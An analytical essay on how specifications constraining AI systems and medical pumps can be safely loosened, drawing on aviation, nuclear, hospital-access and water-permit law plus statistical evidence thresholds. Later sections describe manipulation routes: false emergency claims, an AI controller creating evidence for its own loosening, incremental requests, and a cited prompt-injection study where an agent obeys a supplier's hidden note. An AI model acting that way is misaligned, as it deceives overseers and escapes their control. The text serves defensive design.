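An approver may want to help one patient without changing the limit for everybody. Suppose a doctor needs to give one patient up to 12 units from nine o'clock on Monday to nine o'clock on Tuesday. S is the usual specification, and E is the set of extra treatments permitted for this patient. For those 24 hours, the pump follows S ∪ E, which permits any treatment in either set. The rest of the time, it follows S.

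Starting the exception loosens the specification and ending it tightens the specification again, so nobody needs to approve the end. If everyone forgets about it, the pump returns to the stricter specification. Certificates for S remain valid throughout, as they do after any loosening. A controller that meets only the looser specification must stop operating when the exception ends.

That moment can be dangerous, because if the patient still needs 12 units at nine o'clock on Tuesday, a built-in verifier will start rejecting the rate mid-treatment. The exception therefore has to specify how a treatment finishes as well as when it may begin. For example, it could let a treatment in progress continue while the pump sounds an alarm for the doctor, or require the rate to be lowered gradually.

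An exception also stays narrow only if the facts that define it are correct. Someone who can change the pump's clock can keep Monday's exception in force indefinitely. If the hospital attaches the wrong patient's record to the pump, the wrong person may receive 12 units. If a doctor renews the exception every day for a year, it comes close to a permanent loosening, even though nobody approved a permanent one. Recording the total time under exceptions would reveal this.

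The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a formal procedure for temporarily not enforcing a requirement in a nuclear plant's technical specifications, which are part of its licence. The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* explains that the agency may do this when following the specifications exactly would force a shutdown or change in power without any benefit to health and safety. The procedure is for unanticipated, temporary breaches in unusual circumstances.

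The regulator leaves the technical specification unchanged but declines to act on a breach. People can do this more easily than machines. A verifier built into a pump will block 12 units whatever a regulator has decided, unless someone changes the limit it checks or switches it off. So for an automatic system, not enforcing a requirement means actually loosening it, preferably with an end date.

### Emergency deviation with later review

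US aviation law gives one person, the pilot in command, the authority to break rules in an emergency that leaves no time to ask anyone. Under 14 CFR 91.3 (eCFR, *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*), this pilot is directly responsible for the aircraft and has the final say over its operation. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any rule in that part of the regulations "to the extent required to meet that emergency". The pilot must send a written report if the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks for one.

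eCFR's *§ 107.21 In-flight emergency* gives the remote pilot of a small drone almost the same power, with the same duty to report on request. There is a faster duty for pilots who depart from an instruction of air traffic control. According to the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015), they must notify the controllers as soon as possible and obtain an amended clearance. This lets the controllers keep other aircraft out of the way while the deviation is still going on, which a later report could not do.

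The nuclear rules demand more before anyone acts. Under 10 CFR 50.54(x), as the NRC describes it, a plant may depart from its technical specifications in an emergency without the agency's prior approval when it must act immediately to protect public health and safety. A parallel rule in Part 53 of the same regulations, published by eCFR, sets out the conditions in detail:

- The action must be reasonable, and the plant must need it immediately to protect the public.
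- There must be no immediately apparent action that follows the licence and gives adequate or equivalent protection.
- An operator with a specified type of licence must approve it.

Under 10 CFR 50.54(y), a licensed senior operator, at minimum, must approve a departure under paragraph (x). The NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* clarifies that this is the lowest-ranking person who may approve it. The plant therefore never has to wait for the regulator, but an unlicensed employee can't make the decision alone.

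These rules allow a wide range of actions, but only in narrow circumstances. Nobody could list every action that might save a damaged aircraft, so the regulation lets the pilot deviate from any rule in that part and relies on the pilot to judge what is necessary. A designer can't easily copy this into a formal specification, because "to the extent required" has no obvious measurement and a verifier cannot prove that a controller will satisfy it. If engineers replace it with something measurable, such as a heart rate above 130, the emergency clause can be wrong in the same ways as the rest of the specification.

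If a person makes the judgement in an emergency, the certificate no longer covers what happens then. Suppose a nurse can override the pump's limit. A proof that serious overdose happens at most once in 100,000 treatments then applies only to treatments without an override, unless the world model also predicts when nurses will override the limit and what they will do. The hospital should report the risks separately for treatments with and without an override, since the overall risk could be much higher than the certified limit.

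The regulations also give this authority to a person. If an AI agent could declare an emergency itself, an attacker would only have to convince it that one existed. A false email about a system failure might then do more harm than a false email about an approval, because declaring an emergency would remove many restrictions at once. Later review deters pilots and plant operators, who can lose their licences, but it doesn't deter an attacker who has taken control of an agent. A safer design would let the agent raise the alarm and have a nurse decide whether to override the limit. For cases where no person can respond in time, the designers would have to define and verify a specific emergency action in advance.

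An emergency deviation doesn't change the rule for the next pilot. But when a nurse overrides the pump's limit, the hospital can learn how patients fare at 12 units, which it can't learn from the pump's normal records. Patients whose nurses override the limit are in unusual danger, so their results may not apply to others. Still, repeated overrides for the same reason would suggest that the specification needs a permanent correction.

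### Break-glass access in hospitals

Hospitals have long used an escape hatch of this kind. Their software normally lets only the staff treating a patient open that patient's record, but an emergency doctor may urgently need the record of someone who has just arrived. "Break-glass" access, named after the glass cover on a fire alarm, lets the doctor open the record anyway and logs that they did. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009) argues that care is often too unpredictable to fit strict rules, and that in a crisis the need for information comes before privacy.

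The risk with exceptions to access rules is that staff start using them for everyday work. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined the access logs of a hospital whose record system relied heavily on such exceptions, and found that staff used them too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. This is one early study of one hospital system, and hospitals with different access rules may do better.

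Heavy use of break-the-glass access can mean that staff are looking at records they shouldn't see, or that the normal rules don't match how they work. If a physiotherapist has to break the glass for every second patient, the access rules are too strict for physiotherapists. In practice, the hospital already follows a looser specification than its written one. Correcting the rules would let physiotherapists open the records they need normally and make the remaining exceptions easier to examine.

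Without such a correction, the log can grow too large for anyone to review. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a study from a Norwegian university, simulated two ways of controlling access to records. It concludes that, where access depends on a person's role, a large hospital could not feasibly review every extension of access rights. Checking even a few per cent of the entries would be a very large job. The study suggests that basing access on decisions about a patient's care would probably help.

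For example, suppose staff break the glass 10,000 times a month and a reviewer needs five minutes to check each case. Checking them all would take more than 830 hours, or roughly five full-time employees. If the hospital checks a random 3%, the work falls to 25 hours, but each misuse has a 97% chance of going unreviewed. Reviewing suspicious cases instead, such as when staff open a colleague's record, should catch more misuse for the same effort, provided the hospital knows what misuse looks like.

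AI agents could create the same problem faster. A doctor can open only so many records in a day, but an agent could invoke an exception thousands of times before the first review. A cap on the number of uses would limit the damage. An agent that reached the cap would have to stop and wait for an approver, and its owners would learn that either the agent or its specification needed attention.

Review after the event suits some harms better than others. Staff who know that the hospital may check the log have a reason not to read a neighbour's medical history, but a review can't make them forget what they have read. Nor can it undo a fatal overdose, which is a worse harm. So a pump could reasonably allow break-glass access to a patient's records while keeping a firm upper limit on the dose, with a separate procedure for exceeding it.

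### Weaker safeguards for vetted users

AI companies face a version of this problem in cybersecurity. Someone who asks a model to find a weakness in a program may want to fix it or exploit it, and the request can look the same. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic applied weaker cyber safeguards to vetted users than to the general public. They checked the person in advance instead of trying to infer the purpose of every request.

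Does giving some users extra permission loosen anything if the public's restrictions stay the same? The programmes raise this question, and it would also arise for the formal specifications that guaranteed-safe AI needs, although these safeguards are not specifications of that kind.

A behaviour here means a user paired with a response. Suppose the baseline specification forbids the system to write a working cyberattack for anyone. Allowing it to write one for Maria, a security researcher, adds a pair that was previously forbidden. This is a loosening even though everyone else's permissions stay the same, so a tightening-only rule would block the change.

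Now suppose the baseline already lets the system write such attacks for "verified security researchers". When the company verifies Maria, the text of the specification doesn't change. The set of behaviours it permits doesn't change either, if that set is defined in terms of verified users. Yet the system will now do something for Maria that it would have refused the day before. The list of verified users determines what the specification means in practice, as the definition of "asleep" does for the pump.

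It makes sense to treat adding someone to the list as a loosening, because otherwise an attacker who couldn't change the specification could get the same result by changing the list. An owner may still want a simpler procedure for adding one researcher than for rewriting the rule about researchers. But the AI system should not be able to make either change by itself, and the comparison with the baseline should include everyone on the list.

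The number of users matters because other people are at risk too. When a doctor approves a higher dose, the danger falls mainly on the patient. But a researcher whom a company gives access to a model that can write cyberattacks could attack anyone's computer, as could a thief using the researcher's account. Suppose each vetted account independently has a one in 10,000 chance of serious misuse in a year. The chance of at least one case that year is about 1% with 100 accounts and about 63% with 10,000, even though each user is no more dangerous and every approval met the same standard.

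Refusing access also does harm if it stops defenders from finding weaknesses before attackers do. To reduce the risk without excluding defenders, the company can limit each user to particular tools or to systems they have permission to test. It can also withdraw access at any time without special approval, because withdrawal is a tightening. But withdrawal only prevents new requests, so someone who has already obtained a working attack can still use it.

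## How much evidence should a loosening require?

Suppose a doctor asks the hospital to raise the pump's limit from 10 units an hour to 12. The approver doesn't know whether the current limit protects patients. If it does, raising it will cause overdoses, and if it doesn't, keeping it leaves some patients undertreated. The worse the overdoses would be compared with the undertreatment, the surer the approver should be that the limit is unnecessary before agreeing to raise it.

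### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that the limit is needed. Let H be the harm if the hospital removes a limit that patients need, and B the benefit if it removes one they don't need, both compared with leaving the limit alone. The expected benefit of loosening is (1 − p)B and the expected harm is pH, so loosening pays when

(1 − p)B > pH, or equivalently p < B / (B + H).

If the harm and the benefit are equal, the approver should loosen the limit whenever it is more likely than not to be unnecessary. But if an overdose problem would do 99 times as much harm as better treatment would do good, B / (B + H) is 1/100, and the approver should be at least 99% sure that the limit isn't needed before loosening it.

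Suppose the approver starts at p = 0.2, perhaps because one in five similar limits turned out to be necessary. The odds that the limit isn't needed are then 4 to 1, and they have to reach 99 to 1. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the limit isn't needed divided by the probability of seeing it if the limit is needed. The approver needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99/4, or about 25. In general, the required ratio is (H/B) × p/(1 − p).

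| Harm compared with benefit (H/B) | Loosen when p is below | Likelihood ratio needed from p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | None; p is already low enough |
| 9 | 10% | 2.25 |
| 99 | 1% | About 25 |
| 999 | 0.1% | About 250 |

The required ratio also depends on the starting probability. With H = 99B, an approver who starts at p = 0.5 needs a ratio of 99, and one who starts at p = 0.05 needs only about 5. Two careful approvers can therefore disagree about whether the same evidence is enough, so it helps if they write down p, H and B before they see it.

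Safety engineers reach a similar conclusion without the formula. Drawing on their experience with systems such as aircraft flight control, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that the confidence people need in a safety judgement should rise with the stakes, and that it differs by orders of magnitude between everyday and critical systems. They also want evaluators to ask whether a piece of evidence also supports the opposite claim. For example, if the pump never exceeded 10 units, a year without an overdose is equally likely whether or not 12 units is dangerous. That year's record has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change the approver's opinion.

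The formula adds up harms and benefits regardless of who receives them. That is reasonable for the pump, where the same patients stand to gain and lose, but less reasonable when a company loosens a safeguard for its customers and the danger falls on strangers. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the choice of a tolerable risk as a social and political matter that depends partly on who bears the risk and who benefits. The formula is also of little use when nobody can put even a rough figure on H, as with the worst outcomes people fear from advanced AI, because all we then know about the threshold is that it is close to zero.

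### What trials without an accident can establish

The most obvious evidence for a loosening is a series of trials in which nothing goes wrong. If each treatment at 12 units has a probability r of causing a serious overdose, the probability of no serious overdose in n independent treatments is (1 − r)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly rule out any r for which this probability is below 5%. The largest remaining r is the 95% upper bound, which is about 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

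| Treatments without a serious overdose | 95% upper bound on the overdose rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a hospital needs about 30,000 treatments without a serious overdose. If there is one overdose, it needs about 47,000. The trial is also dangerous. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, the hospital should expect three serious overdoses in 30,000 treatments.

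These figures assume that the treatments are independent and resemble future ones. A thousand treatments of the same ten patients provide little evidence about anyone else. If a tenth of patients clear the drug slowly, only about 3,000 of 30,000 treatments will be theirs, and the bound for this group is 1 in 1,000. The hospital could then raise the limit for the other patients only, or run a longer trial for the slow group.

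An upper bound is not an estimate of the rate, and an approver who has good reasons to think that 12 units is safe can take them into account. Suppose "needed" means that 12 units causes a serious overdose in at least 1 in 1,000 treatments, and "not needed" means that it practically never does. Each treatment without a serious overdose then slightly favours "not needed", and about 3,200 of them give a likelihood ratio of 25. A ratio of 250 takes about 5,500, so evidence ten times stronger requires only about 70% more treatments. The rarity of the feared harm matters much more, because a harm ten times rarer requires ten times as many treatments for the same ratio.

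### Asking again until the answer is yes

An approver who uses a sound test can still go wrong by using it repeatedly. Suppose a test of whether the limit is needed has a 5% error rate, meaning that a dangerous loosening passes one time in 20. If 20 dangerous requests each face an independent test, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

It makes no difference whether 20 people each ask once or one person asks 20 times with fresh data.

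If the approver knows in advance that there will be N requests, testing each one at an error rate of α/N keeps the probability of even one false pass at or below α, as *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (2017) explains. For 20 requests and an overall limit of 5%, the error rate for each test is 0.25%.

Usually nobody knows how many requests will come. One solution is alpha-spending, which *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026) describes for clinical trials that keep adding treatments. The approver gives each request a smaller share of the 5% than the one before, with the shares chosen so that they never total more than 5%, however many requests come. For example, request number i could get 5% divided by i(i + 1). The table applies this to the pump, supposing the hospital had to show each time that the overdose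 rate is below 1 in 10,000.

| Request | Allowed error rate | Treatments needed without a serious overdose |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | About 37,000 |
| 2nd | 0.83% | About 48,000 |
| 10th | 0.045% | About 77,000 |
| 100th | 0.0005% | About 122,000 |

Later requests face a harder test even if they have more merit than the earlier ones. *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020) uses the term "alpha-death" for the extreme case, in which the shares become so small after enough tests that nearly every later request fails. If an AI system sent thousands of requests, the procedure would again become almost a tightening-only rule. Anyone could also exhaust the budget by filing worthless requests, so each requester may need a separate budget.

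Statisticians have developed less severe methods that limit the expected share of passes that are false, instead of the chance of any false pass. Some of these, known as alpha-investing, let a procedure regain part of its error budget each time a test passes. Such methods suit a scientist screening thousands of genes, who can tolerate a few false leads, but they suit safety specifications less well because 19 good loosenings don't offset one disastrous one. Under alpha-investing, a requester could also build up the error budget with easy, harmless requests and then use it on a dangerous one.

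### Watching the results as they come in

Repetition can also happen within a single trial. Suppose the hospital checks its results every week and stops as soon as they look good enough. Each check is another chance to pass by luck, and an ordinary significance test does not correct for this. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces warnings about this practice back to the 1940s and cites a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after looking at whether their results were significant.

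Ramdas and colleagues review statistical methods that stay valid however often people check the data and whenever they stop collecting it. These methods work like a series of bets. A sceptic starts with one unit of money and, before each observation, bets against the hypothesis under test. If the hypothesis is true, the odds are fair and the sceptic can't expect to make money, so growing rich is evidence against it. The sceptic's current fortune is called an e-value. Ville's inequality, set out in *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026), limits how misleading an e-value can be. If the hypothesis is true, the probability that the fortune ever reaches c is at most 1/c.

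For the pump, the hypothesis under test is that 12 units causes a serious overdose in at least 1 in 1,000 treatments. The sceptic bets that the rate is really 1 in 10,000:

1. After a treatment without an overdose, the sceptic's money is multiplied by 0.9999/0.999, a gain of about 0.09%.
2. After an overdose, it is multiplied by 0.0001/0.001, so the sceptic loses 90%.
3. The hospital may raise the limit if the fortune reaches 25.

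Without any overdoses, the fortune reaches 25 after about 3,600 treatments. Each overdose adds about 2,600 treatments. If 12 units is as dangerous as hypothesized, the fortune has at most a 4% chance of ever reaching 25, even if the hospital checks after every patient and continues for years.

This protection lasts only as long as the sceptic keeps betting with the same money. If the hospital abandons a losing trial and starts another with a fresh unit, it gets another 4% chance. Twenty fresh starts could bring the total chance to 56%. A requester who reapplies should therefore submit all the earlier results, including the bad ones. If the requests concern different limits, the approver can combine the two methods and require a larger fortune for each later request.

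Ramdas and colleagues point out that planned peeking does not distort a Bayesian analysis if the starting probabilities reflect what the statistician believed before seeing any data. So an approver who starts at p = 0.2 and updates on every result can stop whenever p falls below 1%. But the approver has to see every result, because either method would give a misleading answer if the approver saw only the best of twenty trials.

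### Evidence from someone who wants a particular answer

Suppose the company that sells the drug would profit from higher doses, and it sends the hospital a report that 12 units is safe. If the limit isn't needed, the company will probably produce such a report. If the limit is needed, it might still produce one by choosing healthy patients, leaving out bad results or inventing data. Let m be the probability that the company could produce an equally convincing report in that case. The report's likelihood ratio is

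P(report | not needed) / P(report | needed) ≤ 1/m,

because the top of the fraction is a probability and can't exceed 1, while the bottom is at least m if the company uses every chance it has.

If m is 0.2, the ratio is at most 5. Starting from odds of 4 to 1, the approver gets to 20 to 1 at best, which leaves about a 5% probability that the limit is needed, still well above the 1% threshold. A ratio of 25 would require m to be 0.04 or less.

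A larger report doesn't raise this limit if the company could invent it as easily as a smaller one. A report of 30,000 treatments without an overdose is then worth at most 5, as is a report of 300, even though 30,000 would be overwhelming evidence if the approver could be certain that they had happened. Reporting real results selectively also weakens the evidence. If the company privately runs 20 tests, each with a 5% error rate, and shows the approver only one that passed, m is at least 0.64 and the result is worth less than 1.6.

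A second report from the same company adds little, since whatever allowed it to produce the first would probably allow it to produce the second. Reports from two unconnected laboratories are better. If m is 0.2 for each and their errors are independent, the combined ratio is 25, provided both would certainly report in favour of a safe loosening. If each would do so only 80% of the time, the ratio is 16, which isn't enough.

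Reducing m is often more practical than collecting more reports. The approver can choose the test before anyone has the data, inspect the original records, or ask someone with nothing to gain to run the trial. If an audit would catch nine in ten misleading reports, m falls from 0.2 to 0.02 and the limit on the ratio rises from 5 to 50.

The same reasoning applies to an AI system that collects the evidence for its own loosening, if it can select or alter the records. It also applies to a message claiming that a doctor has approved a higher dose. Such a message is weak evidence because anyone can write one, so m is close to 1 and so is the ratio. A telephone call to the doctor provides much stronger evidence, because an attacker would have to control the doctor's telephone as well. An interested party may also try to influence the approver directly, which these calculations don't cover.

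### Expanding in small steps from what is known to be safe

Counting accidents is a slow way to learn about a rare harm, because each trial without an accident provides little evidence. Hospitals can learn faster if they can measure something that worsens gradually before the harm occurs. Suppose the drug lowers blood pressure, and patients are safe as long as the upper reading stays at 90 or above. If the reading at a dose of 10 units is far above 90, 10.5 units is probably safe too.

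Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, turned this idea into an algorithm called SafeOpt. It searches for the best setting of a system while trying only settings that it has certified as safe. It needs a "seed set" of settings that people already know to be safe, a safety threshold h, and a number L that limits how fast the measured quantity can change from one setting to the next. It then repeats four steps:

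1. SafeOpt tries a certified setting and records a measurement, which may contain some random error.
2. A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses all the measurements so far to calculate, for each setting, a range that very probably contains the true value.
3. SafeOpt certifies a new setting x′ if some certified setting x satisfies ℓ(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h, where ℓ(x) is the bottom of the range at x, and d is the distance between the two settings.
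4. It looks at the certified settings that might be the best or might allow further expansion, and next tries the one whose range is widest.

For the pump, h is 90. Suppose blood pressure can fall by at most 4 points for each extra unit, so L is 4. If the bottom of the range at 10 units is 98, SafeOpt certifies rates up to 12, because 98 − 4 × 2 = 90. If treatments at 12 units then bring the bottom of the range there to 94, it certifies rates up to 13. If the bottom of the range at 13 units is 90, it certifies no higher rate.

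Sui and colleagues prove that, if the assumptions hold, every setting SafeOpt tries is safe with a probability the user chooses in advance, such as 99%. With the same probability, it eventually finds a setting close to the best one it can reach. It can't reach a safe region if unsafe settings lie in between. It also needs a safe setting to start from. If the hospital has switched to a weaker solution and every rate from 2 to 10 undertreats patients, the pump's current range contains no such setting.

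One of their tests used recordings from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries, where a bad choice of electrodes can be painful and set back recovery. SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the reachable settings, while a standard algorithm with no safety rule chose an unsafe setting fairly quickly. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) extended the method to several safety limits at once and tested it on a flying quadrotor. A pump would need this extension because it has to avoid both undertreatment and dangerously low blood pressure.

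### When the assumptions fail

SafeOpt needs fewer trials because it assumes more about how the system behaves. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that without some such assumption, nobody can certify any course of action as safe, because an untried setting could have any effect. The difficulty is finding assumptions that engineers can check.

To calculate the ranges in the second step, SafeOpt needs an upper bound on the unknown function's norm, a quantity that is larger for functions that vary more sharply. Programmers had usually used a rule of thumb instead of the full calculation. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), researchers ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on the same simulated problem in three ways.

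| How SafeOpt calculated its ranges | Runs that tried an unsafe setting |
|---|---|
| A common rule of thumb | 2,862 |
| The full calculation, with a norm bound that was too low | 1,338 |
| The full calculation, with the correct norm | 0 |

The full calculation was supposed to keep the probability of an unsafe run below 1%, but with the wrong bound it was over 13%. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive this bound from what they usually know about a system. Setting the bound very high doesn't solve the problem, because the ranges can become so wide that SafeOpt never certifies anything new.

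Their alternative drops the norm and relies only on L and a limit E on the measurement error. If a reading at 10 units is 100 and the error is at most 2, the true value is at least 98, and the rest of the calculation is the same as before. The safety guarantee holds with certainty if L and E are right. Engineers can sometimes get L from physics or a detailed simulation. They can't safely estimate it by trying settings at random, because those settings would already have to be safe. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review of the field, says that finding a bound for L in practice is still "not trivial".

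A wrong value of L can hurt somebody at the first step. Suppose blood pressure falls by 4 points between 10 and 11 units, as expected, but by 10 points between 11 and 12. SafeOpt certifies 12 units on the assumption that the reading will be at least 90, but it falls to 84. With smaller steps, the hospital would see the faster fall at 11.2 units and could stop. But the hospital can't use blood pressure to predict an allergic reaction or damage that takes years to appear.

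Unlike a tightening-only rule, SafeOpt can only expand its certified set. If a wrong assumption leads it to certify 12 units, no later measurement makes it withdraw the certificate. Owners who use such a method therefore need a separate way to tighten the specification again, which a tightening-only rule already provides.

Stepwise expansion also requires a sensible way to measure the distance between settings. This is easy for doses, speeds and time limits, but it is much harder to say how far "may read email" is from "may transfer money", or what would count as a small step between them. Owners can still expand such permissions gradually by limiting the number of users, the sums of money or the duration, though success with small sums doesn't prove that large ones are safe.

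### The grounds for relaxing a water permit

An approver can use probabilities to decide how strong the evidence should be, but owners may also want to limit which reasons count. US water law has a written list of acceptable reasons. Under the Clean Water Act, factories and sewage works need permits that limit the pollutants they discharge. Section 402(o) ("Anti-backsliding"), which Congress added in 1987, generally forbids regulators from loosening a permit's limits when they renew or change it. The section covers limits that regulators set by judgement for a particular site and limits based on water quality, though regulators can also relax the water-quality limits under a separate provision of the Act.

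The text, in GovInfo's *Navigation and Navigable Waters*, lists five exceptions. The table pairs each with a rough equivalent for the pump.

| Ground for a less strict limit | Equivalent for the pump |
|---|---|
| Substantial changes to the facility since the permit justify it | The hospital has switched to a weaker solution |
| New information would have justified it originally, or the regulator made a technical or legal mistake | A study shows that patients tolerate 12 units, or someone typed 10 instead of 12 |
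| Events outside the permit holder's control make it necessary, and there is no reasonable remedy | The only drug available during a shortage needs a higher rate |
| The permit holder has received a modification under certain other sections of the law | Another formal procedure has already granted an exception |
| The permit holder installed and properly ran the required equipment but still can't meet the limit | The alarm system can't respond in 5 seconds despite proper maintenance |

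New information counts only if it was unavailable when the regulator issued the permit and would have justified a looser limit at that time. Revised regulations, guidance and test methods don't count, so a polluter can't use this ground merely because the authorities have become more lenient. A similar condition for AI specifications would stop a requester from resubmitting the same evidence to a more sympathetic approver. It would also reduce the number of tests, and so the danger of a false pass.

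The last ground resembles the algorithm that relaxes a time limit to whatever a slow system can achieve. To prevent abuse, the statute requires the permit holder to install the equipment and run it properly first. The new limit may then reflect the level of control the equipment achieved, but it can't be weaker than the national guidelines in force when the permit is renewed.

All five exceptions are subject to a floor. No exception may make a limit less strict than those national guidelines require, or allow a discharge that would violate the water-quality standard for the river or lake. So even a permit holder who proves a technical mistake gets relief only down to the floor. For the pump, the floor might be a rule that no approver at the hospital can allow a rate above 15 units, whatever the evidence. The floor in the water law isn't part of the permit, so people who can change the permit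 can't lower the floor in the same step.

The statute also covers loosenings that add up. Regulators sometimes divide the total pollution that a body of water can take among several polluters. If they later revise the shares, they can cite new information or a mistake as grounds for loosening a limit only if the revisions together reduce the total discharge. A reduction doesn't count if it comes from a polluter that cut its discharge to comply with the law or for reasons unrelated to water quality. A factory that closes therefore doesn't free its share for the others. Owners of an AI specification could likewise require that a set of changes not increase the total risk, even if each change looks justified alone.

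The law names acceptable reasons but doesn't say how sure a regulator has to be that a mistake occurred. A loosening procedure can use both a list of acceptable reasons and a probability threshold. Reviewers would first reject requests that give no acceptable reason, then use the statistics to judge whether the remaining requests meet the threshold.

### Do high thresholds make mistakes permanent?

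Strict requirements could keep a wrong limit in place forever. The pump can't collect evidence about doses it never gives, so the hospital may be unable to meet the standard however wrong the limit is. If the hospital treats 300 suitable patients a year, 30,000 treatments would take a century. Meanwhile, patients who need 12 units don't get them. The benefit B grows with each year the mistake would otherwise last, so an approver who counts only the next month's patients will set the threshold too high.

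Defenders of a high threshold can reply that the hospital could test the loosening in a trial that it can stop and reverse. Such a trial needs less evidence than a permanent loosening because less can go wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone detects it, and whether people could recover from it. In the formula, early detection and recovery reduce H.

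Making a trial small does not by itself reduce the evidence required. If the hospital gives 12 units to one patient in a hundred, H and B are both divided by 100, so their ratio is still 99 and the approver still has to be 99% sure. Supervision does reduce the evidence required, because it lowers the harm without lowering the benefit. Suppose a doctor watches each treatment and can prevent 97% of the harm from an overdose. The ratio falls from 99 to about 3, and the threshold for p rises from 1% to about 25%. An approver who starts at p = 0.2 can then allow the trial without more evidence.

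A trial also produces information, which can justify running it even without supervision. Suppose again that one patient in a hundred receives 12 units, and that this would settle whether the limit is needed. With H = 99B and p = 0.2, the expected harm of the trial is 0.2 × 0.99B, or about 0.2B. There is an 80% chance that the hospital learns the limit is unnecessary and can remove it for everyone, which is worth about 0.8B. On these figures the trial is worthwhile, although the expected harm of removing the limit for everyone immediately would far exceed the benefit. But a small trial settles the question only if the harm is fairly common. If 100 patients show no harm, the upper bound on the harm rate is still 3%. The patients in the trial also bear the risk for everyone else's benefit, so they should be able to refuse.

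Each successful stage can supply the evidence for the next. The hospital might start with supervised treatments at 11 units, move to 12, and remove the supervision only when the likelihood ratio reaches 25. A system under a tightening-only rule would need an exception for these trials, preferably one that expires automatically.

The effects of a loosening have to be reversible, as well as the change to the specification. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) presents an algorithm for robots exploring unfamiliar places that counts a place as safe only if the robot can get there safely and get back. By this standard, a crater is unsafe if the robot can't climb out, even if it can reach the bottom undamaged. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) applies the same condition to robots whose actions have partly random results.

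Many loosenings fail this condition, such as one that leads to a fatal overdose or lets a user obtain a working cyberattack. Some harms also appear only after the trial ends, so the hospital may not know there is anything to reverse. In such cases the approver has no good reason to accept weaker evidence for a trial than for a permanent change, unless the trial can take place where the harm can't spread. For example, a company could test the cyberattack on an isolated network, and a hospital could study the higher dose in laboratory tissue before giving it to anybody.

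## How can a loosening procedure be used for manipulation?

Anyone who wants an AI system to do more has a reason to influence the procedure for loosening its specification. That could be an attacker, a company that sells the drug, a hurried member of staff, or the AI system itself if its training rewards results that the specification blocks. How much each can achieve depends on which part of the procedure they can access.

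### Who proposes, who supplies the evidence and who decides

In every loosening, somebody proposes the change, somebody or something supplies the evidence, and somebody decides. At the hospital, the updater might propose raising the pump's limit from 10 units an hour to 12, the evidence might come from the pump's logs, and a committee of doctors might decide.

A proposer can't permit anything alone, but chooses what the committee considers. The proposer picks the wording, timing and size of each request, and can ask again after a refusal. A proposer can also keep a mistaken limit in place by never asking to loosen it.

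Someone who controls the committee that decides on a loosening needs little or no evidence to get one. Even an honest committee can be manipulated by someone who controls the evidence, because the doctors on it will reach the wrong answer from misleading records even if they reason well. They can discount a report from someone with a stake in the outcome only if they know about that stake.

The danger grows when one party holds several roles. If the updater writes the requests and also keeps the logs, the doctors see only what the updater passes on. Progent, the system that controls an agent's tool calls, has a setting that accepts every expansion. Under that setting, the language model that proposes an expansion also effectively decides on it, so a message that deceives the model is enough to get an expansion accepted.

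### Making a limit look costly

The simplest way to mislead an approver is to report only the true facts that support loosening. Suppose the pump refused 1,000 requests for more than 10 units last year, and the patient did badly in ten of those cases. A report that describes those ten in detail and omits the other 990 makes the limit look far more harmful than it was, even though every statement in the report is true.

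A system can also create the cases used as evidence for loosening a limit. Suppose the controller gives a patient too little of the drug in the morning. By the afternoon the patient needs 12 units to catch up, the verifier blocks the request because the limit is 10, and the log records another patient whom the limit harmed. The entry is accurate, but the limit mattered only because the morning dose was too small. This can happen without anyone planning it. If patients do better after each loosening and engineers train the controller on those results, training may reinforce whatever the controller did beforehand. The log alone would not reveal the problem, but engineers could detect it if a second controller treated similar patients well within 10 units.

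A proposer can also split a large loosening into steps that each look minor. If each of 25 steps raises the risk of overdose by 10%, the final risk is nearly 11 times the original. Other changes are dangerous only in combination. One request might let the pump keep running on a single flow sensor when the other fails. Another might allow 12 units while a doctor watches the sensor readings. If the committee approves both, the doctor may be relying on one faulty sensor.

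*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice when acceptable steps add up to something they prohibited. In one scenario, a user tells an AI agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Following instructions hidden in a supplier's note, the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a report, then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The user allows both the tool and the recipient, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know where the report's contents came from.

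Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% |
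| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% |

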